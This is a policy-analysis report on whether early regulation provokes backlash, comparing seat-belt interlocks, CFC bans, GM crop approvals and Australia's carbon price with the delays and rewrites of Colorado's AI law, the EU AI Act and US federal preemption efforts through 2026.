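The memory of the interlock affected airbag policy for years. In 1976 the transportation secretary, William Coleman, concluded that airbags were practical but suspended the requirement because he expected the public to resist. His successor reinstated it. The Reagan administration withdrew it in 1981, warning among other things that another unpopular rule could turn the public against later safety measures. Some people now make much the same argument about AI. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that officials had not justified the withdrawal. A 1984 rule required carmakers to phase in airbags or automatic belts, but airbags did not become compulsory in all new cars until September 1997, almost 23 years after Congress acted against the interlock.

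The interlock does not explain the whole delay, since carmakers had opposed airbags before it existed and the Reagan administration was cutting regulation generally. Still, officials cited public hostility in two of the main decisions to delay, which is more direct evidence of lasting backlash than AI policy has produced so far. Congress lifted the limit on buzzers in 2012 but still bars NHTSA from requiring an interlock.

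The backlash blocked particular devices but did not end the effort to get people to wear belts. Under the 1984 rule, the government would drop the airbag requirement if states with two-thirds of the population passed suitable belt-wearing laws by 1989. Too few states did so in time, but nearly every state eventually passed such a law. Belt use rose from about 14% in 1984 to about 75% in the early 2000s.

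### Chemicals

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer that protects people from ultraviolet radiation. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) recounts that DuPont, which had more than half of American CFC production capacity, asked regulators to wait two or three years for better evidence.

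Companies that bought CFCs but didn't make them had less reason to wait. In 1975 SC Johnson, a maker of household products, removed them from its aerosols worldwide, and other large companies followed. Federal agencies then banned nearly all CFC aerosols, and companies had to stop making them by December 1978. Shoppers lost very little, because they could buy pump sprays or cans with other propellants. Chemical producers bore most of the cost. By one estimate, American producers lost 20% of the world market because of the ban, while European rivals went on selling CFCs for spray cans.

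In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed extending the limits to other uses. Producers and their customers formed the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to oppose the proposal, much as the backlash view would predict. But Maxwell and Briscoe think the industry no longer needed a lobby to stop further regulation. Public interest had faded once CFCs disappeared from spray cans, scientists soon lowered their estimates of the damage, and the new Reagan administration was unsympathetic. DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes because customers would not pay more for them while CFCs were legal.

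The loss of public interest is better evidence for the displacement view than for the backlash view. Once people had seen the government deal with the CFC use they knew about, few pressed it to deal with refrigerators and industrial solvents.

In 1985 British scientists discovered a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Nobody had yet shown that CFCs caused it, but a hole alarmed people more than a decline in average ozone levels had. DuPont's scientists reviewed the evidence in 1986 and concluded that growing CFC production would significantly damage the ozone layer. That September the Alliance announced its support for international limits, and DuPont followed. A year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to cut production by half. DuPont announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, and in 1990 governments agreed to phase them out by 2000.

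A DuPont official told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of the 1988 decision. Maxwell and Briscoe point out that the company had already understood those effects in 1986. CFCs had become marginally profitable, while DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. Few companies had the skill and money to make the substitutes, and customers would buy them only if governments restricted the cheaper CFCs.

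The aerosol ban had helped put DuPont in this position. It left American producers with spare factories and low prices, so they had less to lose from abandoning CFCs. Their European competitors had faced no such ban, which gave the Americans a reason to prefer an international rule to another national one. The first rule therefore weakened an obstacle to the next, as the theory of policy sequencing predicts. But industry's position changed only after the ozone hole alarmed the public, and the treaty might have come without the aerosol ban.

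According to Maxwell and Briscoe, large producers gained from the treaty and small ones lost, especially in developing countries. This supports the entrenchment view, although DuPont gained less than it had hoped. Electronics manufacturers switched to water-based cleaning instead of waiting for DuPont's substitute. Congress also restricted some of the replacement chemicals and taxed the extra profits that producers made as CFCs became scarce. Maxwell and Briscoe still recommend that environmentalists look for more "coalitions of the green and the greedy", which closely resemble Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists.

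Smith (1998) writes that other members of the Alliance felt betrayed when DuPont abandoned their common position. The Alliance, which companies had founded to fight regulation, survived under a slightly different name. In 2002 it urged governments to keep to the phase-out, as ACHR News' *Alliance Urges Continued Support for Montreal Protocol* (2002) reports. It now supported regulation because its members had already given up CFCs.

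### Crops

In late 1986, four executives from Monsanto, the leading agricultural biotechnology company, visited Vice President George Bush and asked for regulation. The company had no genetically modified food to sell yet. The executives wanted federal rules to reassure a nervous public, according to *Biotechnology Food*, a New York Times investigation (Eichenwald, Kolata and Petersen, 2001). Also in 1986, the Reagan administration divided responsibility for the technology among three agencies under existing laws. This kept the subject largely out of Congress, according to a report quoted in the Los Angeles Times (1999).

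*Why Government Is the Problem (and What to Do about It)*, a polemical book chapter from the 1990s, offers a less flattering explanation, arguing that the biggest companies wanted rules that smaller competitors could not afford. In 1995 some members of Congress tried to stop the EPA from regulating plants that another agency already covered. Monsanto and the industry's main trade association lobbied hard to preserve the EPA's role, although many scientists considered its rules unnecessary. This is a clearer example of large companies defending a burden on their rivals than anything in the history of California's AI bills, though it does not prove their motive.

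But Monsanto didn't want every rule. By the early 1990s its new managers were in a hurry to sell its products. In May 1992 the first Bush administration announced that companies could sell most genetically modified foods without government approval, compulsory tests or special labels. Several scientists at the Food and Drug Administration had objected. Jeremy Rifkin, who led a campaign against the technology, called the decision "the turning point" and told the newspaper that compulsory tests and labels would have made it harder to organise opposition.

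If Rifkin was right, the lack of a strong rule helped to cause a backlash against the technology. But campaigners have a reason to blame their opponents' mistakes, and European history suggests that compulsory approval would not have been enough to prevent one. The European Union had required approval for genetically modified organisms since 1990. According to the Canadian government's chronology, *Canada Initiates WTO Proceedings against the European Union on GMOs*, the EU authorised 18 of them between 1994 and 1998, and some member states then began to ban products it had already approved. By then Europeans had good reason to doubt official promises about food. In 1996, after years of assurances that beef was safe, the British government had admitted that mad cow disease could probably infect people.

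From October 1998 the EU approved no new genetically modified organisms. In June 1999, five governments declared they would block new approvals until the EU adopted rules on labelling and tracing modified ingredients. A stricter directive took effect in 2002, but some governments then asked for further rules on legal liability and on separating modified crops from ordinary ones. The European Commission acknowledged that the freeze had no legal basis. Approvals resumed in May 2004, and a World Trade Organization panel later ruled that the freeze had been illegal (CORDIS's *WTO panel rules EU 'moratorium' on GMOs was illegal*).

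Most of the opponents wanted stricter rules, so this was not the kind of backlash that worries supporters of AI regulation. It does show how an approval system can become a tool for people who want to stop a technology entirely. Some opponents may also have had commercial reasons. Zilberman, Graff and colleagues (2015) note in *The Political Economy of Biotechnology* that crops with built-in pest control reduced pesticide sales, and that many of the pesticide makers that lost business were European, while most of the new seeds came from American companies. They infer the motive from these interests and do not document a lobbying campaign. Still, their account resembles Ball's warning that established industries outside AI could use an AI regulator to protect themselves.

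Europe's strict rules on genetically modified crops have lasted. In June 2026 the European Parliament approved lighter rules for plants with small genetic changes that conventional breeding could also have produced, according to EUbusiness' *Euro-Parliament gives final go-ahead to new GMO techniques for plants* (2026). More extensively modified plants still need full approval, 36 years after the first directive.

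Getting a GM crop approved can be expensive. *A Meta-Analysis of GM Crops Regulatory Approval Costs* (Phillips and Williams, 2023) collects more than 70 estimates, ranging from $73,000 for one trait in one country to $35 million for permission to grow a crop in two countries and import it into five markets. Much of the difference depends on what each researcher counted. The four largest companies reported that a new trait cost an average of $115 million to develop and authorise between 2017 and 2022, with 38%, or about $44 million, spent on regulatory work (Breakthrough Institute's *USDA Regulations Stifle Innovation*).

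Costs on this scale make minor crops unattractive. If a company earns $10 a year from each hectare planted with its trait, it must average 350,000 hectares over ten years to recover $35 million, even ignoring interest. That is a small share of America's maize land but more than American farmers plant with tomatoes. The economist Erik Lichtenberg warned in *Costs of Regulating Transgenic Pest-Protected Plants* (2000) that testing costs could discourage research on such crops and keep out small companies and public breeders. A paper by agricultural scientists, CAST (2018), said that universities and small firms had been "almost entirely excluded" from the market.

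Delays in approval may matter more than regulatory costs. Bayer, Norton and Falck-Zepeda (2010) modelled a virus-resistant tomato in the Philippines and found that quadrupling the regulatory costs reduced the present value of the tomato's returns by 7%, while a three-year delay in approval reduced it by 93%.

The seed industry did become very concentrated. By 2018–20, two companies supplied the seed for 72% of American maize land and 66% of soybean land, according to *Expanded Intellectual Property Protections for Crop Seeds Increase Innovation and Market Power* (Fuglie and MacDonald, 2023). But the paper emphasises patents and mergers, and says only that research and regulatory costs "might deter" new firms. Between 1985 and 2000, larger firms bought about three-quarters of the small and medium-sized companies in biotechnology research, according to the American Antitrust Institute (2022).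 Some of these companies may have sold because they could not afford the approval process, but others would probably have sold anyway to get access to a large company's patents and seed distributors.

### Carbon

Australia's fight over carbon pricing began in 2009, when the governing Labor Party proposed an emissions trading scheme. The leader of the conservative opposition agreed to support it, but his party replaced him, by a single vote, with Tony Abbott, who opposed it. The Greens also voted against the scheme because they thought it was too weak, and the bill failed. Two conservative senators had voted for it, so the Greens' votes would have been enough to pass it.

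Before the 2010 election, the Labor prime minister, Julia Gillard, promised there would be no carbon tax under her government. The election left her dependent on the Greens, who wanted a carbon price, and she agreed to introduce one. From July 2012, a few hundred large emitters had to pay A$23 for every tonne of greenhouse gas. European companies could buy permits for less than half that price.

Companies paid Australia's carbon price to the government, but households paid part of the cost through higher prices. O'Gorman and Jotzo (2014), in *Impact of the Carbon Price on Australia's Electricity Demand, Supply and Emissions*, estimated that the policy raised household electricity prices by about 10% and cut emissions by 11 to 17 million tonnes over its two years.

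The government had tried to prevent a revolt by compensating households. It expected the average household to pay A$9.90 a week more, and gave households an average of A$10.10 a week in tax cuts and higher benefits. In theory, most people would be no worse off. But they could see the cost on their electricity bills, which were already rising steeply for other reasons, and the compensation was harder to notice in their pay.

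Mining and business associations advertised against the carbon price, and Abbott made repealing it a central promise. Gillard's broken pledge made the policy easy to attack. Abbott's former chief of staff, Peta Credlin, said in 2017 that it had not really been a carbon tax, but that their side had made it one and turned the argument into a fight about household budgets. The conservatives won the 2013 election, and parliament repealed the carbon price in July 2014.

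Abbott's government replaced the carbon price with a fund that paid companies to reduce emissions. In 2016 the conservatives also introduced emissions limits for large industrial sites, but these were too loose to require much. Labor returned to power in 2022 and tightened the limits the next year, and they now generally fall by 4.9% a year. The tighter limits were the first serious national obligation on large emitters since the repeal nine years earlier, and they cover a much smaller share of the country's emissions than the carbon price did.

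Parliament kept some of the 2011 programme, including a public bank that invested in clean energy and an agency that funded renewable technology. Companies received money from these bodies but had to pay the carbon price, which fits Patashnik's finding that reforms last longer when powerful groups gain from keeping them. Labor later succeeded partly because it could tighten a system its opponents had created instead of introducing another tax.

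The Australian case is strong evidence that a party can win power while promising to repeal an early rule, and then repeal it. It is less clear that waiting would have helped. If the Greens had accepted the weaker 2009 scheme, it might have lasted longer because companies would have had more time to adjust before the next change of government, but Abbott might also have campaigned against that scheme.

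### Comparing the four cases

The table compares the conditions that seem to have mattered most. The crops column describes Europe.

| | Seat-belt interlock | CFC aerosol ban | Crop approvals | Carbon price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost the public could see | High: the car might not start | Very low | Low: few shoppers wanted the crops | High: electricity bills |
| Substitutes | Poor: airbags were not ready | Good for aerosols; expensive for other uses | Good: ordinary crops | Limited: most electricity came from coal |
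| Divisions within industry | Few | Deep: users against producers, then Americans against Europeans | Deep: seed companies against pesticide makers | Some: clean energy against mining |
| Party conflict | Low | Moderate | Low | Very high |
| Triggering event | None | Ozone hole, 1985 | Mad cow disease, 1996 | None; a long drought had recently ended |
| Fate of the rule | Congress banned it after about a year | Lasted | Governments froze approvals, then tightened the rules | Parliament repealed it after two years |
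| Next major step | Compulsory airbags, 1997 | International treaty, 1987 | Lighter rules for some plants, 2026 | Tighter industrial limits, 2023 |

*Sources: Transportation Research Board; Maxwell and Briscoe; Zilberman and colleagues; EUbusiness; O'Gorman and Jotzo.*

Legislators abolished the two rules whose burdens ordinary people could easily see, the seat-belt interlock and Australia's carbon price. Neither burden was large. Fastening a belt takes a few seconds, and by the government's own figures the carbon price left the average household slightly better off, but people noticed cars that wouldn't start and higher bills. The aerosol ban probably placed a larger burden on DuPont, a single company, than the interlock placed on any driver, but the interlock annoyed millions of voters.

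The interlock and Australia's carbon price both support the concern about backlash, but the interlock is stronger evidence because officials explicitly delayed a later safety rule for fear of a similar reaction. Australia's parties already fought over climate policy before the carbon price existed, so it is hard to separate the law's effect from that of the existing conflict.

The CFC case best supports the hope that early rules lead to stronger ones. A narrow ban on aerosols lasted, changed what the largest producer wanted, and came before a much broader treaty. But little happened in the first half of the 1980s, which fits the view that a modest law can reduce pressure on legislators. The same law can have both effects at different times. If British scientists had not found the ozone hole, historians might now describe the aerosol ban as the measure that ended public interest in CFCs.

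The crop case best supports the entrenchment view, because approval costs and delays burden universities and small firms more than Monsanto. Like Thomas's findings on drugs, it is mainly a warning about what might happen if compulsory testing of AI models became slow and expensive.

By the measures in the table, the American frontier AI laws look more like the aerosol ban than the interlock, because the companies they cover have disagreed about regulation and most people would not notice if a developer had to publish another safety framework. But if a rule made a popular AI model unavailable, its users would notice the same day, and they would see the loss much more clearly than any disaster the rule had prevented.

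### How far the cases apply to AI

Four cases cannot establish how often early rules provoke a backlash. People still write about the interlock because it failed spectacularly, but few drivers could name any of the 19 car safety standards, including rules on brakes, windscreens and steering columns, that began the same federal programme in the 1960s. A fair estimate would need a list of early safety rules compiled without knowledge of how they turned out.

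The outcomes also depended on several conditions at once. Australia's carbon price imposed a visible cost, broke a promise and became part of a bitter party conflict. With only one example, we can't tell whether it would have survived if one of these conditions had been missing. Europe's freeze on new genetically modified crops had as much to do with the mad cow disease crisis as with biotechnology itself.

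AI is also changing faster. Thirteen years passed between the first warning about CFCs and the Montreal Protocol, but the chemicals did not change in that time. If a backlash delayed AI rules for as long as the interlock helped to delay airbags, developers would release many generations of models in the meantime. But a badly designed AI rule might also become irrelevant before anyone organised against it.

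The market for frontier AI is concentrated, as was the market for CFCs, which only five American companies produced in bulk in the late 1970s. With so few producers, one company's change of mind could matter more. But DuPont could sell a replacement for the CFCs it gave up. An AI developer whose model turns out to be too dangerous to release may have nothing else to sell that earns as much, so it would have less reason to welcome a ban.

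AI probably differs most from these earlier cases in the evidence of harm. Scientists could measure ozone, and in 1987 aircraft flying over Antarctica detected the chlorine compound that linked its loss to CFCs. In 1975 biologists agreed to strict limits on their own genetic engineering experiments, and US health officials lifted most of them by the mid-1980s, after hundreds of experiments had failed to produce the dangerous microbes that some had feared. In both cases people could find out who was right without doing too much harm. Nobody can safely run the equivalent experiment for an AI system that might escape human control, and several years without a disaster would not show whether the rules had worked or the danger had never existed.

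## How the first broad AI laws in Colorado and the European Union were delayed and rewritten

Colorado's legislature delayed the state's 2024 AI law once, then replaced it in May 2026, less than seven weeks before it would have taken effect. The next month, the European Union postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems at the centre of its AI Act, which had been due to apply from August. These are the clearest cases so far of governments cutting back early AI laws, but the provisions affected mostly concerned uses of AI rather than frontier safety.

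### Colorado's 2024 law

Colorado's law, SB 24-205, was meant to stop AI systems from discriminating when they help decide who gets a job, a loan or medical care. TSS Colorado's *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024) describes its main duties. If a bank used software to assess loan applications, the software's developer would have had to explain how it had trained the system, document the risk of discrimination, and tell the attorney general about any significant risk it discovered. The bank would have had to run a risk-management programme, review the system every year, tell applicants it was using AI, and let rejected applicants appeal. Both companies would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination.

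The sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, had worked with a Connecticut senator on identical bills for their two states. The Connecticut bill failed after the governor there threatened a veto. Rodriguez went ahead alone, although Governor Jared Polis's administration had asked him to create a task force instead. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) urged Polis to veto the bill, saying legislators had rushed it. Polis signed it "with reservations" on May 17, 2024. He worried that it would hold back the industry, but said the 2026 start date left time to improve it.

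The technology industry split over the bill partly as one would expect if early rules entrench incumbents. The Colorado Sun (2024) reported that the Colorado Technology Association, which represents more than 300 companies, and a local group of AI entrepreneurs objected. Workday, a large seller of human-resources software, congratulated Polis. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, said the bill basically originated in model legislation written by an HR technology company. Workday said it had worked with legislators in Connecticut and other states, but not in Colorado.

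Workday hoped other states would adopt the same approach, and a company that sells software across the country saves money when state rules match. That is a simpler explanation than a wish to burden smaller rivals, though Workday may have wanted that. The law also exempted small businesses from some duties, and Scherer thought that exemption was much too broad.

### Two years of negotiation

Within a month of the signing, Polis, Rodriguez and Attorney General Phil Weiser promised in an open letter to revise the law. According to Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Joins Coalition of Advocates Calling for Pro-Consumer Updates* (2024), 13 labour, consumer and civil rights groups wanted to revise it in the opposite direction, asking legislators to keep its main protections and strengthen enforcement.

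Attorney General Phil Weiser's objections are especially informative because he would have had to enforce the law. In *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318* (Weiser, 2025), he told a Senate committee in May 2025 that the 2024 bill had moved too quickly. He said AI was hard to distinguish from ordinary software, so the law would reach many organisations that only used AI and were unprepared to write impact assessments. Policing them would create "a massive enforcement challenge" for his department. He wanted legislators to make developers responsible for the assessments, exempt start-ups, and delay the law by a year if they could not fix it before their session ended.

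Several leading Democrats, including Governor Jared Polis and US Senator Michael Bennet, asked for a delay in implementing Colorado's AI law, as The Denver Gazette's *Gov. Jared Polis, Democrats press for delay in implementation of AI law* (2025) reported. State Representative Brianna Titone blocked the delay with a filibuster.

That August, Polis put the law on the agenda of a special session he had called mainly to repair the state budget. *Colorado's AI Act* (Simon, 2025) cites an Axios analysis that found more than 100 companies and organisations had hired about 150 lobbyists to influence Rodriguez's rewrite. Negotiators seemed to have a deal on Sunday night, but it collapsed on Monday over a provision that would have made developers and the businesses using their systems jointly liable, so that a victim of discrimination could have recovered the full damages from either one. Rodriguez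 withdrew the provision too late to save the deal.

The legislature settled for moving the start date from February to June 30, 2026. The delay passed 48–14 in the House and 29–3 in the Senate (The Colorado Sun, 2025). Fifteen of the 17 legislators who voted against it were Democrats, and some of them complained that the technology lobby was bullying the legislature.

Simon thought the episode showed that the law was resilient, because 150 lobbyists had delayed it by four months without changing any of its duties. The legislature repealed it less than nine months later.

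### What replaced it

On March 17, 2026, Polis endorsed a new framework that would remove the audit requirements and focus on transparency. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Law to Target Transparency Under Gov. Polis Rewrite* (2026) reports that Polis said a working group of industry and consumer advocates had backed it unanimously.

Three weeks later, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the 2024 law, which was still due to take effect in June. The company argued that the law violated the First Amendment by making developers "embed the state's preferred views" in their systems, according to Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk's xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026). On April 24 the Justice Department (2026) announced it was seeking to join the case, arguing that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, partly because it exempted algorithms designed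 to increase diversity.

The law was soon unenforceable in practice. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on April 27. The law firm Lowenstein (2026) says Weiser had confirmed he would not enforce the law that summer.

Rodriguez and a colleague introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 1, and Polis signed it on May 14. The 2024 bill had passed the House 41–22 and the Senate 28–7. Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) gives the replacement's votes as 57–6 in the House and 34–1 in the Senate. At the first hearing on the replacement, the state branches of the American Civil Liberties Union and the teachers' union supported it, as did the Colorado Technology Association. Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026) lists others who wanted amendments, including Consumer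 Reports and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, but no witness who opposed the bill.

The table compares the two laws using the text of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) and a summary by the law firm Davis Polk (2026).

| What happened | Provisions |
|---|---|
| Dropped | Duty of reasonable care; risk-management programmes; yearly impact assessments; reports to the attorney general about newly discovered risks |
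| Kept, with changes | Notice that a business is using AI; developers' documentation for customers; an explanation after an adverse decision, now within 30 days; correction of wrong personal data; human review where "commercially reasonable" |
| Added | 60 days to correct most violations before the state sues, until 2030; rules for dividing fault between developers and users in discrimination cases; a ban on contracts that shift that liability; a duty on the attorney general to write detailed rules |

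Colorado's new framework, which Davis Polk calls "decidedly narrower", requires less of the companies that make and use AI software but covers more kinds of it. According to PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026), the old law applied where AI was a "substantial factor" in a decision, while the new one applies where AI "materially influences" a decision, even if a person has the final say.

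Larger businesses probably gained the most from the change. The 2024 law had already exempted many businesses with fewer than 50 employees from risk programmes and impact assessments, so dropping those duties helped them little. The new law has no general exemption for small businesses.

The legislature gave Weiser's department $46,190 to implement the law in its first year, assuming the work would take less than half of one full-time employee. The law covers lending, hiring, housing and insurance across the state, so this small budget suggests enforcement will be light.

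### The argument moves to the attorney general's rules

The new law left important details to Weiser, so businesses began lobbying his office instead of the legislature. His office published draft rules on August 11, 2026. The legal blog Byte Back (2026) explains that the draft extended obligations to "midstream developers" and set out what counts as meaningful human review. A revised draft followed in October.

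Under the October draft, officials would presume that software had influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw the software's output about a person and then reached a matching conclusion. A bank could rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that a loan officer had independently reviewed substantial information. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, objected that the presumption treats correlation as causation, because a careful reviewer will often agree with an accurate tool.

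The Chamber also wanted the final rules published at least 12 months before they apply, with an official estimate of their cost. Weiser's office had offered to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted, but the Chamber pointed out that such a promise is not binding. The law requires Weiser to adopt rules by January 1, 2027, the day most of the law takes effect.

The Chamber asked for a veto of Colorado's AI law in 2024, and it was still pressing for weaker requirements two years later, after the state had repealed that law. By October 2026, though, it was arguing about definitions and deadlines, and it praised some of the changes Weiser's office had already made.

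### How the European Union's act changed before it applied

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act regulated AI systems according to their use and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Member governments added some provisions for such systems in 2022 but left most of the details for later. After ChatGPT appeared that November, the European Parliament went further, voting in June 2023 for specific duties on developers of large models.

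In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct in place of binding rules for general-purpose AI models. France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha, which were trying to catch up with American developers, had lobbied against binding rules. In December, negotiators agreed on basic duties for all developers of general-purpose models and heavier duties for developers of the most capable models.

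The campaign for delay grew after the act became law in 2024. That September Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, published a report that partly blamed regulation for Europe's weak competitiveness. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, Mistral and the chip-equipment maker ASML, asked for a two-year pause on the rules for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The Commission refused, and the rules for general-purpose models took effect in August as planned.

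The high-risk rules also had a practical problem, because Europe's standards bodies were far behind schedule on the technical standards companies would use to comply. Sweden's prime minister called for a pause in June 2025, and in November France and Germany asked for a one-year delay to the high-risk rules. That month the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the act. The Parliament approved the final version in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and member governments approved it on June 29.

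The table shows the main changes, based on Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and EUbusiness's *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

| Part of the act | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Standalone high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |
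| National "sandboxes", where companies can test AI under supervision | August 2026 | August 2027 |
| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market | August 2026 | December 2026 |
| Ban on "nudifier" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material | None | December 2026 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |

The omnibus also removed machinery from the act's direct scope and let the Commission write AI safety requirements under the separate machinery law. For medical devices, toys and lifts, it created a way to set aside duties that duplicate existing rules. The Commission's proposal extended some of the relief for small firms, such as simpler documentation and lower maximum fines, to companies with up to about 750 employees.

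The omnibus did not change the duties of general-purpose model developers or the date when they can first be fined. It clarified the European AI Office's powers over systems that a developer builds on its own model, such as a chatbot that OpenAI builds on a model it trained. National authorities remain in charge in some areas, including policing, border control and finance.

### Too far or not far enough

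Raposo, who thinks the act regulates high-risk systems too heavily, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". In her view, the EU postponed the rules without fixing them. Digital-rights groups think the changes go too far. Before the vote, more than 100 civil society organisations called the EU's wider digital package, which also loosened privacy law, the biggest rollback of digital rights in EU history.

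*Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) describes Politico's interviews with 17 companies, consultancies and trade bodies. Many of them found the EU's simplification drive too slow and complicated. They were discussing the whole programme, which also covers chemicals, energy and farming, so their answers are weak evidence of what they think about the AI changes.

Whether Raposo or the digital-rights groups are right depends partly on what happens by December 2027. If the high-risk rules take effect then, companies will have gained 16 months but will still face most of the same duties. But Colorado's first delay also left every duty in place, and the legislature used the extra time to agree on a weaker law. Companies that expect a second delay in Europe have less reason to prepare, and their lack of preparation could become a reason to grant one.

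### What caused the retreats

Three explanations for the delays and rewrites are plausible: backlash against early rules, ordinary correction of bad drafting, and outside pressure, either from fear of economic competition or from the US government.

Colorado did have the kind of backlash that worries supporters of AI regulation. Businesses organised against the law before Polis signed it, kept up the pressure for two years, and sent a remarkable number of lobbyists to a six-day session. But backlash does not easily explain how the fight ended. If opponents had simply overpowered the law's supporters, they would not have needed a unanimous agreement with consumer advocates, and the civil liberties union would probably not have testified for the result.

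The evidence for faulty drafting is stronger. Polis and Weiser, both Democrats, said the law needed work before there was any federal threat or lawsuit. Weiser was not a habitual opponent of regulation; in 2024 his office worried that the bill had too few guardrails, according to TSS Colorado. In Europe, rules that lacked technical standards would have been hard to enforce, and the overlap with product-safety law was a real defect.

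However, correcting mistakes does not explain everything legislators removed. Weiser had suggested moving impact assessments from the businesses that use AI to its developers. The final law dropped them for both, along with the duty of reasonable care. The 13 advocacy groups had asked for more enforcement of the same law. The drafting problems gave everyone a reason to reopen the law, but the outcome also depended on who had bargaining power.

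xAI probably deserves little credit for the rewrite of Colorado's law, because the working group agreed on its framework before xAI sued and before the Justice Department intervened. The lawsuit may have made legislators hurry, since they had only weeks left. Proskauer (2026), a law firm, wrote that the lawsuit reflected a growing concern that efforts to amend the law might fail before its start date.

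Federal pressure had begun earlier. In *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress RE*, Colorado's attorney general objected to a draft executive order that threatened to withhold federal money from the state because of its AI law. He also said the law had "much room for improvement", a view he had expressed before the threat. After Colorado repealed the 2024 law, a federal proposal in July 2026 still singled it out, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026).

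The American government pressed Europe too. Vice President JD Vance attacked excessive AI regulation at a Paris summit in February 2025, and that August President Trump threatened tariffs on countries with digital rules he considered discriminatory. But Europe's own worries about competitiveness, together with the missing standards, explain the EU's changes better than American pressure does. If American pressure had decided the outcome, the EU would probably have relaxed its duties on general-purpose models, since most of the leading developers are American. It kept those duties and gave the main relief to users and makers of high-risk systems, including many European manufacturers.

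The provisions that governments cut back had also not yet taken effect. Colorado gave businesses 21 months to prepare, and they could use that time to lobby. Because the law was not yet in force, no rejected job applicant had won an appeal under it. The EU kept its bans on practices such as social scoring, which had applied since February 2025, and its rules for AI models, which had applied since that August. This fits the idea that laws need time to create supporters. But legislators also tend to give the longest lead times to the most burdensome rules, which would have been the most likely targets anyway.

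### Whether later rules became harder to pass

Colorado's legislature remained interested in regulating AI. On May 29, 2026, fifteen days after signing the replacement, Polis signed the Chatbot Safety Act (Colorado Department of Law, 2026). Legislative staff described the regulation of AI and other information technology as "a strong legislative priority" that year (Vivek, 2026, *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence*). The EU law that postponed the high-risk rules also banned nudifier apps, after users of xAI's chatbot Grok had made large numbers of sexualised images of real people.

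These new rules show that lawmakers can cut back one AI law and still pass another. But a ban on apps that undress photographs of strangers is fairly easy to pass, because most people immediately see the reason for it and few companies want to defend such apps in public. A bill requiring developers to prove that a frontier model cannot help build a biological weapon would face different opponents, and its supporters would have fewer obvious victims to point to.

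The AI Act may, however, have made a companion law harder to pass. In February 2025 the European Commission abandoned a proposed directive that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue, saying it saw no prospect of agreement. Companies had argued that the AI Act already burdened them enough. The omnibus cannot have caused the withdrawal, because the Commission proposed it nine months later.

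In Colorado, the compromise could make the duty of reasonable care harder to restore, because its supporters would have to reopen an agreement that industry and consumer groups both accepted and persuade legislators who voted for it almost unanimously. That would be closer to a weak law displacing a stronger one than to a backlash. Neither Colorado nor the EU has tried to pass a stricter frontier safety rule since revising its law, so the effect on such rules is still unknown.

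## The national fight over AI rules in the United States, 2025 to 2026

Opponents of state AI laws can ask Congress to preempt them all at once instead of fighting each one separately. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. In the Senate, Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, negotiated a five-year version with Ted Cruz of Texas, then withdrew her support because she thought it left children and performers unprotected. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. That margin exaggerates the opposition, since even Cruz, the moratorium's main champion, voted to remove it once the deal collapsed.

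The moratorium cannot have been a response to a state frontier safety law, because no state had one until California enacted SB 53 almost three months later. Its supporters may have been thinking of SB 1047, or of the RAISE Act, which New York's legislature had just passed, but they were also trying to stop state rules on matters such as deepfakes and hiring software. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, writes that the moratorium would have preempted all state laws aimed specifically at AI and replaced them with "essentially nothing".

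### From a ban on state laws to bills that spare them

An attempt to add preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill failed late in 2025, and President Trump then issued his executive order against those laws. A president cannot override a state law by order, so federal agencies have to sue the state or threaten its funding. Illinois still passed the strictest of the three frontier AI laws seven months after the order.

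In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, revived preemption as part of a bargain. Their 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, the largest frontier developers would have had to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents, and hire a federally licensed organisation to check their compliance twice a year. They could have faced penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations. As written, these duties were tougher than those in any of the state laws they would have replaced.

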